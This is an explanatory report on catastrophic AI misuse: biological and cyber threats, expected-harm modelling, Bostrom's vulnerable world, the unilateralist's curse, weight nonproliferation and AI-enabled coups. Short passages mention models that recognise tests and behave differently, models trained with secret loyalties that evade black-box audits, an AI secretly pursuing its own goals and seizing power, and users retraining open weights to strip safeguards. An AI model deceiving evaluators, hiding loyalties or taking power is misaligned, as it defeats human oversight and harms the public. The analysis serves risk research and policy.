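# Catastrophic risk from AI misuse: biological and cyber threats, concentrated control and the AI race

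## The four factors and how a catastrophe estimate is built

AI misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Much of it so far has been ordinary crime. For example, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior officials and gain access to accounts or money. People could also use AI to kill on a large scale, wreck systems that whole countries depend on, or take and keep political power. Debate about these extreme cases focuses on four factors: biological threats, cyber threats, concentrated control over AI, and the race to build it.

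*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended) and systemic risk (harm emerges as AI spreads through economies and institutions, with no single culprit). In misuse, the danger comes from the person using the system, which may work exactly as its makers designed it. Much of the argument about misuse is therefore about who might misuse AI, what they can already do, and what stands in their way.

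### The four factors

Biological and cyber threats are direct routes to mass harm. Someone with a harmful aim uses a capable model to help carry out an attack, and people die or systems fail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the biological route into a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). The capability is a hazard rather than a harm in itself because it is dual-use. A model that could assist an attacker can also assist medical research, and a tool that finds software flaws is useful both to people who patch them and to people who exploit them.

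Concentration of control is the degree to which a few people or bodies decide how to build and use the most capable AI. It creates a third route to catastrophe, in which a company's leaders, a faction or a government seize power by using AI systems that nobody else has. It also affects the risk of biological and cyber attacks. When only a handful of companies hold the strongest models, they can refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are. Once someone releases a comparable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), nobody can take it back. Concentration may therefore make a pandemic harder to start, even though it makes a seizure of power easier. Grey and Segerie class concentration as a systemic risk because it doesn't always involve misuse, and power can accumulate in a few hands without anybody planning it.

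Racing causes harm only indirectly, when pressure from close rivals changes how long developers test their models, how strong they make their safeguards and how readily they release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes one mechanism: if one company adopts weaker safety triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. Grey and Segerie call race dynamics a "risk amplifier". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, instead lists competition as a risk of its own, beside weapons and cyberattacks. The amplifier view is easier to use in a numerical estimate. Racing is then included in the estimates for other risks as something that raises them, and adding it as a separate item would count some of the same deaths twice.

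AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now complete work that takes human experts many hours, although the World Internet Conference still finds them unreliable on complex real-world tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several developers no longer rule out a high risk of biological or cyber misuse from their own models. It also puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day.

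### Actors, exposure and uplift

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might carry out an attack. Analysts of cyberattacks often rank actors on a five-step scale developed by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Exposure is how open a society is to a given kind of attack, considering who could attempt it and what defences exist. A hospital with offline backups is less exposed to ransomware than one without them, even against the same attackers. AI can raise exposure by helping attackers or lower it by helping defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, calls the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance and notes that it can shift in ways that are hard to predict.

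Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI capability. Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with AI than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the baseline. Uplift and marginal risk can differ greatly, though people often confuse them. A model may triple a novice's success rate at some laboratory task and add almost no risk, if no novice with bad intentions wants to do it or if they still can't complete some later stage of the attack. A small uplift matters a lot when thousands of people are already trying.

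### What counts as a catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold at which harm becomes a catastrophe. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk because it requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage it. Other thresholds come from forecasting studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected estimates of epidemic risk from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The institute used a slightly different threshold in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which compared forecasts with the result of a laboratory trial.

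| Source | Deaths or people affected | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion in property | a single incident |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemic forecast | more than 100,000 deaths | none | one human-caused epidemic |
| Forecasting Research Institute, laboratory forecast | at least 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | one human-caused outbreak |
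| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | five years |
| Chin | several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | none | not stated |
| Grey and Segerie | about 10% of the world's population affected | none | not stated |

The death counts span more than four orders of magnitude, but the dollar amounts vary less. Dividing one column by the other gives about $20 million per casualty for SB 53 and $10 million per death for the laboratory forecast, but only $100,000 per death for the expert survey. An expert who thinks of money therefore applies a much lower threshold in that survey than one who thinks of deaths. Anterola and colleagues put the cost of global cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so a 4% increase would reach $100 billion if losses are summed over the whole five years. The survey also places damage to institutions, such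 as "authoritarian lock-in", at the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these anchors may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths.

SB 53 has the lowest thresholds but a narrow scope. It covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Cyberattacks that a person steers closely seem to fall outside it, as do harm from information already public in similar form and lawful activity of the federal government. It does not list seizures of power.

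The threshold for a catastrophe affects the probabilities people report. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, run by Karger and colleagues, used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite that stricter threshold in explaining why forecasting tournaments produced chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below those of their own panel. Two people who agree completely about the world can give answers a hundred times apart if one is thinking of a bad epidemic and the other of the near-collapse of civilisation.

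### Expected harm, with and without AI

Risk analysts in many industries multiply how often something starts, how likely it is to run its full course, and how much damage it then does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this practice to AI, and Anterola and colleagues use it for misuse in this form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

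They work it out separately for each type of attack and add the results. The marginal form takes the same product twice and subtracts:

marginal risk = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at some kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victims $50 million. Expected harm is 100 × 2% × $50 million, or $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts to 200 and raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm becomes 200 × 3% × $50 million, or $300 million a year. The marginal risk from AI is the difference, $200 million a year.

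More attempts alone would have added $100 million, and a higher success rate alone $50 million. The remaining $50 million comes from both rising at once, so looking at each effect of AI in isolation tends to understate the total. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes. The 100 attempts might be 20 groups trying five times each, and the 200 might be 25 groups trying eight times each. AI can draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones, and a measure that stops newcomers may do nothing about established gangs.

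The estimate also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a number that represents access. It is 1 for a model that anybody can use through a public interface, less than 1 if the developer vets its customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, since users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. They call this number "exposure", a narrower sense of the word than the one above. If vetting prevented nine-tenths of the added harm, the $200 million in the example would fall to $20 million. Nobody knows whether any real vetting scheme works that well, and the values in their model are their own assumptions.

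The subtraction also depends on what "without AI" means. Suppose a rival's model is already on sale and has raised expected harm to $280 million. A new model that raises it to $300 million adds $200 million compared with a world without AI, but only $20 million compared with the world as it stands. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed historical baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, whereas a moving one allows "risk creep". For example, ten models in a row could each add a tolerable $20 million, and no developer would have to account for the total increase of $200 million.

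Expected harm and the chance of a catastrophe are different measures. The invented criminals cause $300 million of damage a year with AI, but no single attack comes close to SB 53's $1 billion threshold. A catastrophe estimate also depends on how often an attack does far more damage than average. If one successful attack in a thousand got out of control and caused more than $1 billion in damage, the annual chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.2% with the two yearly successes without AI, and about 0.6% with the six with AI. Biological estimates, by contrast, often involve few attempts and enormous harm. For example, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates a rise in the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, with no such deaths in most years.

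### Chains of steps and runs of years

An attacker's overall success rate, such as 2%, usually combines the chances of several steps. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so the overall chance is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked. For example, with four easy steps (90% each) and one hard step (3%), the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.03, or about 2%.

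An AI model that made all four easy steps certain would raise the total only to 3%, while one that made the hard step as easy as the others would raise it to 59%. An impressive result on one part of an attack may therefore change the total very little or a great deal, depending on whether that part was the bottleneck. If an attacker has alternative ways through a step, the step fails only if every alternative fails. Two independent ways with chances of 30% and 20% give the step a success chance of 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

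Estimates that multiply a long chain of steps can mislead. If half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest pass each 10% of the time, the average pass rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because most people who pass the first step are skilled. Anterola and colleagues list this kind of correlation among the things their model neglects. Murray and colleagues add that splitting a chain too finely can leave out routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have implicitly included.

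Time needs its own conversion. If the chance of a catastrophe in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study put the annual baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% compounds to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%. Comparing a five-year survey with an annual forecast requires the reverse conversion. For example, a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year.

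The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the risk in one year doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years. Neither assumption is very likely to hold for AI. If the annual chance changes, we multiply together each year's chance of avoiding a catastrophe and subtract the result from 1. Two years at 0.3% followed by three at 1.5% give a total risk of about 5%. A first attack might also change the risk in later years, by prompting governments to tighten defences or by inspiring imitators.

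### Where the numbers come from

Very few of these inputs are measured directly. Researchers instead have benchmark scores, human trials, incident counts and expert judgement, each of which provides evidence on a different question.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. It is cheap and repeatable, and allows comparison between models. But it measures what the model can do in a test, which is only weak evidence of what a particular criminal would achieve with it against a defended target. Scores can also be noisy. Anterola and colleagues note that a model that completes a simulated network attack in two runs out of ten could have a true completion rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Some models can now recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, which the *Singapore Consensus* says has already confounded some evaluations.

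In human trials, researchers measure uplift directly by giving AI to some participants, withholding it from others, and comparing how well they do. However, the participants are volunteers rather than terrorists, and a trial usually covers only part of an attack. Murray and colleagues also point out that these trials are expensive and go out of date quickly, because each describes one model at one time.

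Incident counts record actual attacks, so they are the natural source for a baseline. But there are still too few recorded AI-assisted attacks for much statistical work, and the count of catastrophes may be zero. A count of zero is evidence of low risk, but weaker evidence than it seems, because fifty years without an event would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual chance of almost 6%.

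Expert judgement has to fill the gaps. Murray and colleagues ask specialists to suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would complete a given step. The experts answer alone, discuss, and answer again, giving a range as well as a best guess. As a check, the researchers hid three false probabilities in a set of twelve sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past cases to draw on.

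Forecasters have much less evidence about catastrophes, so their estimates vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's laboratory study, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophic outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Experts can also misjudge how fast AI will improve. Most participants in the institute's epidemic study expected no model to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. That mistake does not settle whether the same people were right about how much such a model would raise the risk.

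## The view that wide access to dangerous capabilities is the main threat

People who see wide access as the main threat worry most about the number of attempts, one term in the expected-harm formula. Few people want to kill strangers on a large scale, and hardly any of them have the means. If a technology gave everyone the means, the number of attempts would depend only on how many people wanted to make one, and among eight billion people, at least one probably would.

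The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

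### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

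In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would mean telling them why, which would spread the secret further. If the US government banned nuclear physics, the students and professors it expelled would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. Confiscating the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments then keep order with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely.

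The people and governments in this story are no worse than the real ones of the 1930s. The only difference is the physics, and nobody knew in advance how that would turn out.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than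 half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Policing that stops attacks before they happen |
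| 2a | A few powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Strong global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, devastating flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever uses it first |

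Wide access is the problem in Type 1. Bostrom's examples come from nuclear physics and biotechnology, and he mentions AI mainly as a possible source of Type 2a. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) link AI to Type 1 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, using the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a similar group with expert help from AI could kill far more.

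A biological capability can be too dangerous to spread even if it remains far out of reach for most people, because a single success could be catastrophic. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the team could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

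### How the number of capable people changes the risk

Suppose k people are capable of an attack, and each has a chance q of attempting one in a given year. If they decide independently, the earlier formula for risk over several years applies, with people in place of years, and the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − q)^k

The table sets q at one in a million. The last column also uses the 2% success rate from the invented example in the previous section.

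| Capable people (k) | Average attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 18% |

The people in the bottom row are no more malicious than those in the top row, but their greater number alone makes an attempt nearly certain every year rather than expected once a century.

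Making people less malicious helps little once k is large. With 10 million capable people, halving q still leaves a 99.3% chance of at least one attempt, and q would have to fall a thousandfold to bring the chance back to 1%. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so devastation might take one attacker or thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, a range of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by roughly 8%, within the 5% to 10% that Bostrom suggests.

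The weakest input is q. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. But that is a share of people, while q is a yearly rate, and someone may spend decades wanting to destroy the world without trying to. People also don't decide independently. Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea, which would raise q in later years.

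How likely a "capable" attacker is to succeed matters just as much. If AI gave each attacker a 0.002% chance of success instead of 2%, the annual chance of a successful attack with 10 million capable people would be about 0.02%, the same as in the top row. The calculation shows why the number of capable people matters, but it isn't evidence that any particular model makes millions of people capable.

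### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who have a dangerous capability depends partly on who decides to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning people will release too much if each can act alone. For example, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same and had not, but his decision alone was enough to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

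In their model, N agents each want to act only if the action would benefit everyone. The true value of the action is V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake and acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as for many attackers, except that the harm comes from honest mistakes instead of malice.

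Suppose several AI developers could each release a dangerous model whose true value is −1. Each estimates that value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is positive. A single developer would wrongly release it 16% of the time. With four developers the chance of a release is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The chance rises even if the estimates are accurate on average, because it takes only one overly optimistic developer to release the model.

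Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back enough to remove the group's bias. They could pool their evidence, take a majority vote, or each demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every group of agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could manage the curse without talking to each other, but they doubt that people can usually do the necessary calculation.

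They also raise the objection that dissidents and mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include everyone the decision affects.

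The model fits AI developers imperfectly. They read much of the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, and each additional developer adds less risk than the formula implies. But the model also leaves out self-interest. Developers may gain profit or prestige from a release, which would make a harmful release more likely.

### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix safeguards that prove weak. Once it publishes the weights, people can run copies on their own computers, and the company can't see what they ask or switch the copies off. Hendrycks and colleagues call such weights "irreversibly proliferated" and compare them to published instructions for a biological weapon.

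Besides removing the safeguards, users can train a model further on dangerous material, or find ways to make it more capable than pre-release tests showed. A developer therefore has to judge both the model it has and what others might turn it into years later. A developer that withholds a safe model by mistake can release it later, but releasing a dangerous one by mistake raises k permanently. Bostrom and colleagues note that irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse worse for the same reason.

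Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that publishing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to create biological weapons. They accept that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, but they reject a commitment to publish weights regardless of what the model can do.

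### The nonproliferation programme

Wide access also helps defenders, so restricting it makes sense only if attackers would gain more. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers would gain more in biology, because a pathogen can spread much faster than researchers can develop a treatment. They argue the same for attacks on power grids and water systems, which often run old software that operators can't update without interrupting the service. Web browsers are more resilient because they get frequent updates. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe.

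Hendrycks and colleagues model their programme on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, track the chips, and require them to report their location and shut down if smuggled. Developers would secure their models' weights against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think protection against the most capable states would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers US companies depend on, so they don't ask for it. States would also agree to ban releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

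The public would still use advanced models, but through managed access. Developers would block dangerous biological requests from ordinary users but answer them for virologists whose identity and purpose they had checked. They could withdraw access from anyone who abused it. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if someone used their models to cause a disaster.

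In the earlier example, cutting the number of people with access from 10 million to 10,000 lowers the annual chance of an attempt from 99.995% to 1%. If one in a hundred of the people excluded got around the checks, the chance would be about 10%. Real checks might do worse, because someone planning an attack will try harder than most people to get past them.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution". It gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, so its value depends on how long the restrictions hold and how well governments use the time. Bostrom takes a similar view of partial measures in biotechnology, such as background checks for laboratory staff, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He thinks these measures are a prudent start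 but would cover only some dangers, perhaps temporarily.

### Surveillance, and the power it creates

If anyone could make a weapon from household objects, restricting materials would not prevent attacks. Bostrom thinks states would then need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing one. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. A single state that refused to take part could leave everyone else exposed, so the system would also require a global authority strong enough to make every state participate.

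Waiting until the danger is obvious before building such a system might not work, because building it would take years, while a blogger could explain a newly discovered method of mass killing within days of its publication. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

The main objection is that these measures would be very useful to a tyrant. Bostrom himself calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Managed access raises a milder version of the same problem, since a few companies and governments would keep capabilities that they deny to everyone else.

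Bostrom replies that the system could require several independent bodies to agree before it operated, and could show each body only the information it needed. A careful project begun in calm times might also forestall a cruder one begun in panic after an attack. He thinks that even an overall increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and says that the strength of the case is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. His main argument does not require these safeguards, however, and he acknowledges that, in theory, a single dominant superpower able to impose protection on everyone else in an emergency would also meet the need.

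Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a government project to build superintelligence and dominate the world, and they also oppose giving everyone the weights of dangerous models. Under their plan, several responsible states would have the most dangerous models, and each could threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to gain a monopoly. Within each country, they prefer testing and liability to nationalisation, and they suggest giving every citizen control over a share of computing power. The plan better addresses the fear of one state ruling the world than the fear of a government using AI against its own people, which rival states would have much less reason to stop.

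## The view that concentrated control is the main threat

Some researchers worry less about terrorists than about the people who already control the most capable AI. The case for restriction depends on how many people could attempt an attack, and very few people will ever run a leading AI company or a major state. But each of them would be far more likely to succeed than a terrorist, and might keep power permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, along with human extinction, as does Bales (2025) in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*.

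The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think that the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

### The power to refuse

Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that soldiers and police come from the population they control, so a government that harms that population too badly risks losing the protection of its soldiers and police.

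Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If machines that always obey replace 45 of the 50, only five people are left who might refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%.

Soldiers don't decide independently whether to go along with a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control could fail in a state that depends on AI, draws on research showing that military units are more likely to comply when a coup seems to have support. This may help explain why other forces did not intervene when 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, or when ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forethought cites these cases to argue that a plotter might need to control only a small part of an automated army. But the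 cases also show that tiny groups could seize some states without any AI. In mature democracies, soldiers usually stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. A robot would obey regardless of what other units did, unless its developers had trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. The institute doesn't expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law. But it could still result from ordinary design decisions by people who aren't planning a coup. For example, an army in a crisis might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. A company might train its AI engineers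 to follow any legal instruction, because stricter ethical limits would slow them down.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. It could do more damage than a human spy, because a developer can derive a whole workforce from one compromised system, and that workforce can pass the loyalty on to the systems it helps build. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with secret loyalties. Auditors without access to the models' internals rarely caught them, but checks of the training data reliably found the tampering. However, a company's leaders usually decide whether outsiders can see that data.

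The remaining factor is exclusive access to superior capabilities, such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Forethought expects rising costs and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading developers, and the first developer to automate AI research to widen its lead over the others. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after full automation. About three years separated OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT, so a rival only four months behind could have far weaker systems. Forethought acknowledges that cheap imitation and theft might increase the number of leading developers instead, but considers this less likely. Within the leading company, security rules might restrict access to the best system to a few executives or officials.

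Each factor can strengthen the others. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey only him could order them to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI systems. A president with exclusive access to an expert AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

### A president's route and a company's route

Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the government no longer needs them. The president can monitor and target opponents on a scale that would once have required thousands of willing employees. Later, during a confrontation with a foreign power, the army hurriedly deploys robots that answer to him as commander-in-chief. If the legislature then tries to restrain him, he can use the robots against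 it.

According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, democracies now erode more often through leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. AI could help such a leader with propaganda, surveillance and legal strategy long before armed robots are in use.

A company executive would start with more control over his own organisation and less over the state. He could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then have them build a secret loyalty into later models without any employee knowing. The army's contractors might use those models to design weapons because no others were as good, and the company might be the only organisation with enough expertise to inspect them. Once the army had deployed the weapons widely, the executive could order them to seize power. Forethought also considers plotters who hack the army's robots or secretly build their own. Building their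 own would work even if the army had automated nothing.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, warns that a company could also gain power over a government unintentionally if the government came to depend on the company's systems for critical operations.

A successful plotter could then replace even loyal supporters with AI, and strikes would no longer threaten the economy. For these reasons, Forethought thinks such a regime could be unusually stable. However, an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals might help with the coup and then take power itself.

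This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anybody seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. If AI supplied these instead, governments might have less reason to listen to voters, as in states that live on oil revenue. Elections could continue but matter less and less, and eventually even politicians might have little say in what the state did. There would be no plotter to stop, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and questions their assumption that AI progress would continue uninterrupted.

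### Which steps need more advanced AI

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that AI would need to be far more capable than it was then to notably raise the risk of a coup. Some steps toward a coup would require less of an advance than others.

| Step | What it requires | Possible at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the best model for insiders | A decision by a company or government | Yes |
| Monitor citizens on a large scale | Cameras, face recognition and language models | Yes |
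| Make a system put one leader's orders first | A decision about training or procurement | Yes |
| Hide a loyalty from outside testers | Control over training | In test models |
| Replace most of a company's AI researchers | AI that can run research with little supervision | Partly |
| Keep a decisive lead over everyone else | Progress too fast for rivals to copy | Not shown; open-weight models follow within about 3 to 12 months |
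| Replace most soldiers and officials | Reliable AI agents and capable robots | No |

Companies already use models internally before anyone else can. Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 but did not release it until June. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos, and the forum writer callumzc argued that this in effect let the company decide who could defend critical infrastructure. Such power is still far from control of a state.

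Robots are much further behind. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it says significant technical progress is needed before robots can match humans at every task. Until then, a plotter still has to worry that human soldiers will refuse orders. Existing AI is therefore more useful to an elected leader weakening a democracy from within than to anyone trying to replace an army. But well before AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous, armies and governments may decide whose orders their future systems will obey, and those rules could be hard to change later.

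### Whether anyone would stop it

Critics can reply that a plotter would face laws against coups, competing companies with similar technology, and foreign states unwilling to accept domination. Bales bases his analysis on the assumption that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, and notes that other nations and corporations could check the United States even after the Cold War. But he does not argue for this assumption, and he still thinks people should take extreme concentration of power seriously.

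The law is only a partial safeguard, since courts and legislatures rely on people to enforce their decisions, and a plotter would replace those people with AI. Forethought also worries that AI trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a far-fetched legal argument for a coup that human soldiers might dismiss, especially if it came from a commander the AI was trained to obey.

Competing companies offer better protection if their systems are about equally capable, because the companies can then inspect and monitor each other's systems. Forethought considers the danger serious even with several leading developers, but significantly higher with only one. A president might also be able to demand special access from all of the developers, and competition would then do little to stop him.

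The reply about foreign states depends on how quickly a lead can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers two groups that follow the same path of economic growth, with one further along it. If the leader is L years ahead and output doubles every d years, its economy is

2^(L/d)

times as large as its rival's. With a doubling time of 20 years, a one-year lead is worth about 3.5%. If AI cut the doubling time to three months, the same lead would make the leader's economy 16 times as large. The leader might then use its temporary advantage to gain permanent dominance.

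This calculation assumes that the rival can't copy the technology, steal it or attack before the gap widens. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of the Forethought report, a commenter suggests that a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon after a coup at home, but concedes that the argument fails if the race is very tight. Close rivals might therefore prevent a plotter from ruling the world, but they would do much less to prevent the takeover of a single country.

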